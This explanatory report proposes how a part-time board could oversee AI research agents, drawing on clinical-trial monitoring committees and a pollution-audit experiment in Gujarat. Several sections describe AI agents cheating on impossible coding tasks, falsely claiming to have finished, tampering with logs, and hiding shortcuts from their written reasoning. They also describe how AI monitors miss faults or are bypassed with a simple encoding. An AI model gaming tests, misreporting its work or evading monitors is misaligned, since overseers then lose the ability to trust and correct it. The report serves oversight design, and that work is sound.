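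People overseeing AI agents can't always tell what to flag. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool to help people decide which AI-written papers to read. Pal and Mueller tried it on the output of FARS, a multi-agent system that ran for more than 417 hours from February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. Of the 103 papers they studied, about three quarters got middling scores from an automated reviewer, so the scores alone did little to narrow the search. The low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods or too little statistical testing. Pal and Mueller suggest spending more time on borderline papers, and they acknowledge that their tool can't verify a paper's claims. A bad paper that wrongly gets a high score might therefore receive less human attention than a mediocre one scored accurately.

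### What AI monitors can catch

An AI monitor can read every run, which no group of people can do. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of research agents with four monitors. The first screens the user's request and can refuse it. The second follows the agents' discussions and steps in when they turn harmful. The third checks how the agents use simulated scientific instruments, and the fourth reviews the finished paper against the ethics rules of major conferences.

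In the main test, a language model scored the safety of each system's work on 20 risky biology tasks, with 5 as the best score. Two earlier AI scientist systems both averaged 2.45. SafeScientist averaged 3.30 without its request monitor, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim of a 35% improvement. With the monitor on, the average rose to 4.83, but the system refused 90% of the tasks, and Zhu and colleagues gave every refusal a 5. The two tasks it accepted must have averaged about 3.3, roughly the same as the average without the monitor. The monitor therefore raised the score through refusals, which may be the right response to dangerous biology tasks, but it didn't make the accepted work safer.

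The more informative results are for the instrument monitor, which raised the share of safe instrument calls from 5.8% to 47.5% when a malicious user gave the instructions. With a well-meaning user, the share rose only from 43.3% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues also report large gains from a monitor that stepped in as agents summarised their discussion, but they label those values as placeholders in the caption, so the gains deserve little weight. The request monitor refused 79% of harmful requests on average, including disguised ones, but 54% when the attacker used one simple encoding.

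These tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, and covered dangerous science, not sabotage of AI research. Newer monitors are probably better, but their protection is likely to remain partial. A board should ask for a monitor's results on accepted work separately from its refusals.

False alarms are another limit. Suppose a monitor reads all 2,000 daily runs in the worked example, catches every fault, and wrongly flags 1% of the good runs. If one run in 10,000 is faulty, it raises about 20 false alarms a day and one true alarm every five days on average. Staff would have to check about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and they would be tempted to raise the threshold for raising an alarm.

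There is good reason for the monitor to report to the board as well as to the project team, which has a deadline and loses time to each alarm. The board could receive the most serious alarms directly, along with weekly counts of the rest, and the team could need the board's agreement to change an alarm threshold. The board would still depend on staff to investigate most alarms, but staff could no longer make the monitor less sensitive without anyone outside the project knowing.

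### Why copies make poor reviewers

In Zhu and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o was both the default model for SafeScientist's agents and the judge of their safety. This setup is convenient and common, but the judge may well miss the same problems that the agents miss. Ding and colleagues mention a similar problem with ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry. Its developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator.

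*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why automating alignment research could be dangerous even if no agent is scheming. Agents that share weights, training methods and data tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval makes this worse because it removes the mistakes people notice and leaves those they don't. The agents' work could then lead a developer to believe its next model is safe when it isn't.

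Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry especially about how people combine evidence. Suppose twenty agents each estimate how risky a new model is, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their estimates is then only about as precise as the average of two independent ones, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9. A board that received twenty favourable reports would think it had far more evidence than it did. Nobody knows the real correlation, and an error that all the agents share doesn't show up as disagreement.

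Cautious readers will probably trust AI-written research less. For them, the main harm would be wasted effort, because a million papers might persuade a cautious developer only as much as a few thousand would have before. This is less reassuring when a company wants to release a model and has many papers supporting its case. Human scientists also share biases, and whole fields have been wrong for decades, but they could usually correct themselves after an experiment failed. A developer may not get that chance after it deploys a dangerous model.

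Even a reviewer model from a different developer isn't fully independent, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Where possible, a check should not depend on any model's judgement. For example, a program can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid or that a file hasn't changed. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks that can be checked this way "crisp". Judging whether a set of safety tests is good enough to justify a release is a "fuzzy" task, for which no such program exists. A board should save its few hours for fuzzy tasks.

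### What the records can leave out

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read this text for signs of trouble. This works only if the model writes down what it is going to do, and research by Anthropic suggests that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer. Training could make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Mentions of shortcuts would fall in both cases, so counting them wouldn't show whether the model was taking fewer.

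This matters for a board because the damage would happen in training, before the system under review exists, and the board couldn't detect it from a monitor's log. The board should ask whether the developer ever trained the model on its written reasoning, even by accident, and request tests that compare what the model wrote with what it did.

Agents' reports of their own work also need checking. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of attempts, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Most real tasks are possible, so the everyday rates should be lower, but staff should still use test results rather than agents' reports to determine which tasks are complete.

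A record made outside the agents' reach is more reliable than the agents' own reports. If the network gateway logs every connection, the log will include any that an agent leaves out of its report. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July, so it's worth testing whether agents could alter the gateway's log.

A complete record can still be hard to understand. Under the principle of legibility, people should be able to follow why an agent did something, as well as reconstruct what it did. Agents sometimes make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writing a test for scheming names the file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model taking the test to its purpose. A reviewer looking for errors in the code might overlook the name, though it is clearly visible.

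### More autonomy, and how to take it back

Developers can let agents do more without approval as the agents prove reliable, and random sampling can help define how much proof is needed. If staff check 3,000 randomly chosen downloads and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is bad. That may be enough to stop requiring approval for routine downloads, but not for changes to the main training code, where one bad change in 1,000 is too many. If staff check the tally every week until it looks good enough, they will be wrong more often than 95% confidence implies, a problem familiar to clinical trial monitors.

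The evidence also gets out of date. Developers have to start collecting it again when they switch to a new model, but an agent can change even with the same model, because it keeps notes from earlier tasks and acts on them later. Under the principle of runtime assurance, developers should check that a running system still behaves as it did when they approved it. In practice, they save copies of the agents' memory so that they can restore an earlier one, screen new entries before agents rely on them, and look for changes in behaviour with software that doesn't depend on the agents' own reports.

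*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act. Many AI research systems won't fall into the Act's high-risk category, but the first step the paper recommends is still useful for them. The developer lists everything its agents do outside the system, where their data goes, which other systems they connect to, and whom they affect. Staff can then compare the list with what the agents did in a given week and spot anything that isn't on it, such as a message board.

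When something does stand out, staff need a less drastic response than shutting everything down, or they will hesitate to respond at all. They could first slow the agents' use of tools, then cut them off from sensitive systems, and stop them completely if that fails. Interruptibility also means being able to undo what the agents have done, using controls that the agents can't touch. In a group, stopping only the agent that misbehaved may achieve little. If it has posted its method where 1,200 others can read it, staff also have to freeze the shared memory.

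### What a part-time board can do

Suppose a board has five members who each give two days a month. Together they work 80 hours a month, while 400 agents running around the clock work 288,000. The board doesn't have time to watch the system itself, but it can check whether the people and programs that do are effective.

| Principle | Daily work of staff | What a part-time board can do |
|---|---|---|
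| Human oversight | Decide on requests and investigate alarms | Choose which actions need approval, and have someone plant bad requests |
| Legibility | Keep records that link each result to the decisions behind it | Pick a result and ask staff to explain it from the records |
| Runtime assurance | Compare the agents' behaviour and memory with the approved versions | Decide whether a change is large enough to reopen the design review |
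| Interruptibility | Slow, isolate or stop agents, and undo their work | Order an unannounced stop and see how long it takes |

Most of the board's items are tests that it can order in a few minutes and whose results it can understand without reading logs. Suppose it asks an outside tester to plant ten faults over a month, without telling the staff when. If the staff find nine of them, each within a day, the monitoring is probably decent, at least for faults of that kind. If they find only three, the board has learned more about the monitoring than it would from a long presentation. The tester has to choose harmless faults and remove any that the staff miss.

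In an emergency, staff must be able to stop the system without asking the board, because an attack like the one in July can be over before the next meeting. One board member could be on call to hear about serious alarms within hours, and the full board could later set the terms for restarting.

If the board has time to read only one document, it should probably be the list of alarms that staff closed without taking action, with the reason for each. The list will be much shorter than the logs, and most of the reasons will be good. But when a company overlooks warning signs for two months, as OpenAI did, an outsider would have the best chance of finding them in this list, provided that someone had recorded them as alarms.

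## How clinical trial monitors decide when to stop

When AI agents cause ten incidents in a month, a safety board must judge whether the system has become dangerous or the incidents were bad luck. Doctors who run clinical trials face the same problem with deaths, because some patients would die on any treatment. If they stop a trial after every cluster of deaths, they will abandon good drugs, but if they wait for certainty, they will harm patients. Many trials give this judgement to a data monitoring committee. An advisory group proposed formal committees of this kind to the US National Heart Institute in 1967, reasoning that the people running a trial can't be fully objective about its early results.

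### The committee and its charter

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that would replace guidance from 2006, was still not final when Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* discussed it. American rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness. A typical committee has three to nine outside experts, including one or two statisticians, and meets once or twice a year, according to the University of Washington course slides *Interim Monitoring*.

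The members agree to a written charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It lists the questions the committee will answer, the recommendations it can make, the data it will see, when it will meet, and who may attend. It also contains the statistical criteria for stopping early. Setting these before the committee sees any results prevents it from choosing criteria that give the answer it wants.

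Meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) and the investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data with the committee. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare patients on the drug with patients on the placebo. Normally nobody else sees these unblinded results until the trial ends. An investigator who knew that the drug was doing badly might steer sicker patients away from it, and a sponsor might change what the trial measures. If another trial reports a new side effect, a sponsor that has not seen its own trial's results can change the trial without being suspected of acting on them.

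After the closed session, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change, pause or stop the trial, and shares only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor makes the decision because it is legally responsible for the trial. Sponsors almost always accept the recommendation, according to the University of Washington slides. The FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, so a sponsor that rejects one may have to explain why to the agency.

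An AI developer can't copy all of this secrecy, because engineers need to see incidents to fix them. It could still keep some things from the project team, such as which faults an outside tester has planted, and the board could discuss the results without the project's managers present.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Even if a drug does nothing, the patients who take it will do slightly better or worse than the others by chance. Statisticians therefore calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. By convention, a p-value of 5% or less counts as significant, so a single analysis of a useless drug gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

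Each time a committee looks at the data, it has another chance of raising a false alarm. With a 5% chance at each look, five independent looks would have a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, probability of at least one false alarm. In a trial, each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree, and the probability for five evenly spaced looks is about 14%. With twenty looks it is about 25%, and a committee that kept looking forever would eventually raise a false alarm.

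The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives p-value thresholds for five looks under three well-known rules. A trial can stop if its p-value is at or below the threshold for that look.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.85% | 0.1% |
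| 4 | 1.58% | 2.28% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.17% | 5% |

Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look at the data, which makes the final test much harder to pass, so the trial needs more patients. Pocock advised against using it. In an example from the University of Washington slides, a trial that needed 165 patients per group without monitoring would, with four looks, need 168 under an O'Brien-Fleming type of rule and 195 under a Pocock type.

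The O'Brien-Fleming rule works with the z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A single analysis needs a z-score of 1.96 to reach the 5% level. With five looks, the requirement at look i is

z = 4.56 / √i

The trial therefore needs a z-score of 4.56 at the first look but only 2.04 at the last. Early results have to be overwhelming to justify stopping, but the final threshold is only slightly stricter than it would be without interim looks.

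The Haybittle-Peto rule is simpler. It relies on the Bonferroni inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. Four looks at 0.1% add at most 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a false positive, so a final threshold of 4.6% would keep the total at or below 5%. The version in the table leaves the final threshold at 5%, which puts the total slightly over. The rule can give odd results, since a p-value of 0.2% at the fourth look isn't enough to stop the trial, but a weaker result of 4% at the fifth counts as success. Because the inequality holds for any statistic and any timing, the rule also works for counts of incidents.

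Committees that can't fix their meeting dates in advance use a method by Lan and DeMets. It sets how much of the trial's allowed 5% chance of a false positive they may have used by the time a given share of the data has arrived.

Sponsors need stopping rules mostly to avoid declaring success too soon. The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, although checking the data repeatedly can produce false alarms about harm too. For an AI research system, a needless pause wastes some computing time, while a missed problem could end up in the next model, so a board should probably also require less proof of harm than of benefit.

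### The drugs that fixed the heartbeat

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would reduce the risk of sudden death, as most heart specialists already believed. Such heartbeats make sudden death more likely, and the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed them. Doctors were already prescribing the first two, and some thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to one of the drugs, and to look only for a benefit.

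*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes a monitoring board that met before enrolment began and asked for stronger evidence of benefit. The board also wanted an advisory boundary for harm, though it did not expect to need one. To stay objective, its members chose to see the two groups labelled only X and Y.

By September 1988, there had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in group X and 19 among 571 in group Y. The board decided that 22 deaths, about 5% of the number it expected by the end of the trial, were too few to act on. It did not ask which group was taking the drugs, and planned to meet again in six months. DeMets and Friedman later found that these figures had crossed the boundary for harm, but that they were incomplete. Late reports raised the deaths to 10 and 22, a difference that was still worrying but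 would not have crossed the boundary.

The trial's data centre summarised the results every month, and in January 1989 it warned the sponsor that they had become more extreme. On 2 March the board learned that the group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search for unreported deaths. In April, after only 15% of the expected sudden deaths had occurred, it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%).

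Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and its early results looked slightly favourable. In the original design, every patient took a drug during the first two weeks, while doctors checked whether it worked for them, so nobody could tell whether the number of deaths in that period was normal. The board had the trial redesigned so that some patients got a placebo during those weeks instead. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine in the first two weeks and 3 on placebo, and the board recommended stopping moricizine as well.

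The University of Washington slides conclude that board members should know which group is which, because otherwise they fall back on their preconceptions. This seems right, though the late reports make it doubtful that a fully informed board should have stopped the trial in September. It would probably have waited less than six months to meet again. A board overseeing agents will also have incomplete counts, because staff find some incidents weeks after they happen. Before concluding that last month was quiet, the board should ask how many of that month's incidents staff have yet to investigate.

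Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats, as regulators had approved them to do. Anyone who tracked only heartbeats would have judged the drugs a success. A developer that tracks only its monitor's alarms could make a similar mistake if a change to the AI agents reduces the alarms but not the incidents.

### The monitors who objected in public

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Trial Met Primary Efficacy Endpoint in Preventing COVID-19* reported that the company's vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic illness, based on 141 cases. The monitoring board, which had been following the data itself, objected within a day. NIH had formed the board, which also oversaw other vaccine trials. National Geographic, citing the Washington Post, reported that the board had seen estimates between 69% and 74% and had advised the company to include them.

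In a letter, the board accused AstraZeneca of releasing the number that was "most favorable for the study" instead of the most recent and complete one (Fortune, 2021). The board also notified the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute helping to fund the trial. The institute then announced that the company might have used "outdated information" (CIDRAP, *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*).

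Two days later, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) gave a new efficacy figure of 76%, with a confidence interval from 68% to 82%, based on 190 cases. Another 14 possible cases still needed checking.

In the company's defence, the trial plan allowed an interim analysis after 75 cases. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the board had approved this one the Friday before, with data up to 17 February. The board had advised the company to make sure newer, unconfirmed cases wouldn't change the result much. The company's team looked at them, decided they wouldn't, and left them out of the announcement. Its executives were upset that nobody had raised the concerns with them before the institute went public. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, later said he had never questioned the data.

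The newer cases were less favorable to the vaccine than the three-point change suggests. Twice as many people got the vaccine as the placebo, so an efficacy of 79% on 141 cases implies about 42 cases among the vaccinated and 99 on placebo. The second announcement implies about 62 and 128. Of the 49 added cases, then, roughly 20 were among the vaccinated and 29 on placebo, which on their own would give an efficacy of about 66%. That estimate is very rough because it comes from rounded figures and few cases, but it helps explain why the board cared about the cut-off date.

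The board could contradict the company because it had seen the data and had someone to report its objection to. AI companies that publish incident rates will also choose which weeks to include. A charter could set the cut-off date in advance and let the board read the announcement before it is published.

### A stopping rule for agents

In this hypothetical example, the 400 agents from the worked design review run around the clock, and an incident is an attempt by an agent to use something it has no permission to use. Past records show an average of two incidents per 10,000 agent-hours. The agents reach 10,000 agent-hours every 25 hours, so staff count the incidents about once a day.

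If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k incidents in one period is

P(k) = 2^k × e^(−2) / k!

The probabilities of zero to five incidents add up to 98.3%, so six or more will occur by chance 1.7% of the time, and seven or more 0.45% of the time.

The board first approves a trial run of five periods, or a little over five days, and accepts a 5% risk of stopping it needlessly. By the Bonferroni inequality, each look can have a false alarm rate of up to 1%. A threshold of six incidents gives a rate of 1.7%, which is too high, but a threshold of seven meets the limit. With a threshold of seven, the risk of a needless stop over the five looks is at most 2.3%. The board writes into the charter that the system stops at seven incidents in a period, and six lead to an investigation while the agents keep working.

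The system keeps operating after the trial run, and the board never reaches a final review of the data. No fixed threshold can hold the overall false alarm rate at 5% indefinitely, so the board should instead decide how often it can tolerate a needless stop.

| Stop at | Chance per period if nothing has changed | Average time between needless stops | Average time to stop if the incident rate triples |
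|---|---|---|---|
| 6 incidents | 1.7% | 2 months | 1.9 days |
| 7 incidents | 0.45% | 7 to 8 months | 2.6 days |
| 8 incidents | 0.11% | 2.6 years | 4.1 days |

Seven still looks reasonable. If each incident could do serious damage, the board might prefer six and accept a needless stop every two months.

Daily counts are slow to catch smaller increases. If the incident rate only doubles, a threshold of seven incidents a day takes about nine days on average to stop the system. The board can add a second rule that covers a longer period. At the usual rate, staff would expect 14 incidents in 70,000 agent-hours, or about a week, and would see 25 or more by chance about 0.5% of the time. If the rate had doubled, the chance of reaching 25 in a given week would be roughly three in four.

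In a clinical trial, the boundary for harm is usually advisory, and a committee decides whether to stop. A part-time board can't meet quickly enough to stop agents, so software should stop them when the count reaches the threshold, and the board can then decide whether they restart. For short trials, where a committee may have little time to help, the FDA suggests pausing before moving to a higher dose. The equivalent for agents would be a pause before the developer goes from 40 agents to 400.

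### Where agents differ from patients

The arrhythmia board knew how many deaths to expect because half the patients were taking a placebo. The agents have no control group, and the expected rate of two incidents comes from old records that may be wrong. If the true rate has always been three, a count of seven or more will occur by chance 3.4% of the time, and the system will stop needlessly about once a month.

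When a developer replaces the model behind its agents, it can create a control group by randomly assigning half of the tasks to agents on the old model for a few days. If the new model then caused 12 of the 15 incidents, the board would have good evidence against it, because if both models were equally likely to cause incidents, the new one would cause 12 or more of the 15 only 1.8% of the time. Running the old model for longer costs money, and the comparison shows only whether the new model is worse than the old one, not whether either is safe.

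A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, while agents keep changing, so the expected rate can go out of date. The monitor changes too. If engineers improve it and it starts catching twice as many incidents, the count will double and the system will stop, although the agents are behaving as before. A rule that ignored this would give the team a reason not to improve its monitor. The board should let staff reset the expected rate when the monitor changes, but only after running the old and new versions on the same logs.

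The Poisson calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, as heart attacks in different patients mostly are. But agents that share a model can all fall for the same trick at about the same time. If incidents always came in groups of three but still averaged two incidents per period, a count of seven or more would require at least three groups, and the probability of that happening by chance would be 3% instead of 0.45%. The board could count each group as one incident, but then a fault that affected 300 agents at once would also count as one. Counting causes and affected agents separately, with a threshold for each, would be safer.

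The worst failures may not appear in the data a board sees beforehand. AstraZeneca's monitors searched specifically for a rare blood clot in the brain and found no cases among 21,583 vaccinated people. By the rule of thumb used for sampling agents' logs, that result ruled out only risks above about 1 in 7,000. After millions of people had been vaccinated, European regulators put the reported risk of unusual clots at about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a trial of this size would have no cases about 80% of the time, so the monitors were unlikely to find the problem even though they did their job properly.

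Regulators could still act after the first blood clots linked to a vaccine, and several European countries paused its use, but if an AI agent plants a back door in the next model, the first case may already be disastrous. The FDA notes that some reactions, such as a severe skin disorder called Stevens-Johnson syndrome, are so distinctive that a single case can implicate a drug. A board can likewise list actions, such as disabling a monitor or copying model weights, and have the system stop at the first attempt at any of them, even a failed one.

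## Independence from the organisation under review

The board monitoring AstraZeneca's trial could contradict the company in public partly because NIH, not the company, had formed it. QinetiQ was in a weaker position when it signed off the Nimrod safety case because it was anxious not to lose the project team's business.

Independence has several parts, and an outsider can check each of them.

| Part | What to check | Warning sign |
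|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who picks the members, and on what grounds can anyone dismiss them? | The chief executive can replace a member at will |
| Payment | Who pays, and can they cut the money after a bad report? | Management sets the board's budget every year |
| Length of term | Is the term fixed, and who decides on a second one? | One-year terms that management may renew |
| Outside interests | Do members own shares in the company, consult for it or rely on its grants? | A member loses money if a launch slips |
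| Later employment | Can members go to work for the company afterwards? | Former members often join its staff |
| Own staff | Who does the board's research? | Company employees write its briefings |
| Freedom to publish | Who has to approve a report? | The company can veto it |

A body can do well on some measures of independence and still be unreliable. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards in the scheme. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The reports went to the regulator as well as the plant,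 so a plant couldn't simply withhold a bad one.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories, and randomly chose 233 of them for new rules. The other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

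1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

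Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% of them exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%.

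These results allow a rough estimate of how often readings that auditors reported as within the limit were actually over it. Under the old rules, about 34% were, compared with about 44% of all readings, so the regulator learned very little from a report that a reading was within the limit. Under the new rules, only about 8% were, compared with 38% of all readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

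Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules, a difference that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those high readings were genuine, because the plants had a record of violations.

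Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. According to its own records, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to get them punished, so the auditors' independence was useful largely because the regulator had authority.

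Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. According to J-PAL, since 2015 software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price. 3ie, which supported the study, attributes the adoption to unusual local conditions, including court supervision and broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system wasn't working.

### What the experiment can and can't show about AI

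Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise when they began. The changes probably depended on each other. For example, without repeat measurements, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

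The old system may have been so bad that almost any reform would have helped, which is a good reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere. Biased AI evaluators are more likely to soften their wording or choose a narrow set of tests than to invent numbers.

The larger difference is that a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, while nobody can measure whether a safety case for an AI research system is right, and two honest reviewers may disagree about it. Paying reviewers for accuracy would therefore work only for the parts of a review that have a checkable answer, such as whether agents' permissions match the approved list. For those parts, a board could repeat the first reviewer's checks with little extra work by having a second reviewer check a random fifth of the logs that the first one cleared.

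Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all qualified to do roughly the same job. Far fewer organisations can assess an AI research system, and a random draw might send a specialist in biological weapons to review the software that coordinates the agents.

The finding most likely to apply to AI companies is that the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant they reviewed no longer chose and paid them. Even if an AI company hires reviewers of good character, the terms on which it hires them could still affect how truthfully they report.

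### Can anyone trust a reviewer whom the developer pays?

The case against such reviewers can be set out in steps:

1. The developer controls something the reviewer needs.
2. The developer prefers favourable findings.
3. Reviewers who need something from a client tend to give the client the findings it prefers.
4. Readers can't tell which findings a reviewer has softened.
5. Therefore, readers shouldn't trust the findings of a reviewer whom the developer pays.

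Reviewers can reduce their dependence on AI developers by limiting how much funding they need from them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it gets at most 10% of its revenue from for-profit AI developers and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gets about 20% of its funding from earned revenue. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies give it most of their money as donations not tied to any project, though they can still stop donating. Companies also control access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that assessors who want to test a developer's next model have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, even if they work for free.

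The second premise isn't always true. A company that pays someone to break into its network usually wants to hear about every weakness, because an attacker could use any it doesn't know about. But it may be much less keen to see those weaknesses published the week before a launch. The premise is therefore less likely to hold for private advice to engineers than for a public verdict.

Reviewers have reputations to protect, which could count against the third premise. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. However, reputation did not protect Enron's investors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

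Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't be impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results count against the strongest form of this view, since the same firms became much more accurate when their terms changed. They still weren't fully accurate, as 39% of their readings for particles in smoke fell just below the limit under the new terms, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

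As for the fourth premise, readers may know that reports are unreliable in general without knowing which ones are false. Gujarat's regulator was in this position. It thought the audits were useless for enforcement and barely looked at them, so it made little use of the honest ones either.

The conclusion is too strong even if all four premises are true, because they only justify discounting a favourable finding, by an amount that depends on the terms of the reviewer's work. An unfavourable finding is more credible when the reviewer had a reason to avoid it, so the premises give no reason to ignore it.

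### Ways to loosen the tie

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay assessors in place of the developer and rotate them after a set period. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million at mid-2025 spending levels. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessments could stop paying. A levy required by law wouldn't have this problem.

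A trust can do something similar for a single company. If the company pays several years in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, a bad report can't affect this year's budget, but the pressure returns as the money runs low. A company that picks the trustees also keeps some influence over what they control, such as the advisory board's budget or, with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, seats on the board of directors.

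A third party could also assign reviewers without handling their payment. A regulator might keep a list of qualified firms and match them to developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where reviewers need a long time to learn how a client works. A non-renewable term of two or three years would give reviewers time to understand an AI research system without giving them a reason to please its owner.

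*Frontier AI Auditing* also considers having insurers pay for audits. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want the truth about the risks they cover, but a flaw that agents introduce into an unreleased model may never lead to a claim. The paper does not yet recommend a payment model and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be under the EU's code of practice.

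A reviewer may hope for a job at the company or have just left one there, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. It would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and have everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It acknowledges that people who leave a private company often can't sell their shares quickly.

The paper also discusses limits on the share of annual fees an auditor may earn from one client, typically 10% or 15% in other fields. These limits would be hard to meet in AI. An auditor whose only clients were six leading developers would get at least a sixth of its revenue, or about 17%, from one of them. It would need other kinds of client, or the limit would have to be higher.

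*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal. This non-profit would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could check an audit by having another auditor redo it with the same access, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. To prevent capture, the non-profit's board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members.

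A body that oversees auditors would need legal backing to have much power. If it followed the financial model, it would also leave the original conflict of interest in place, because American companies still hire and pay their own auditors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party did the same.

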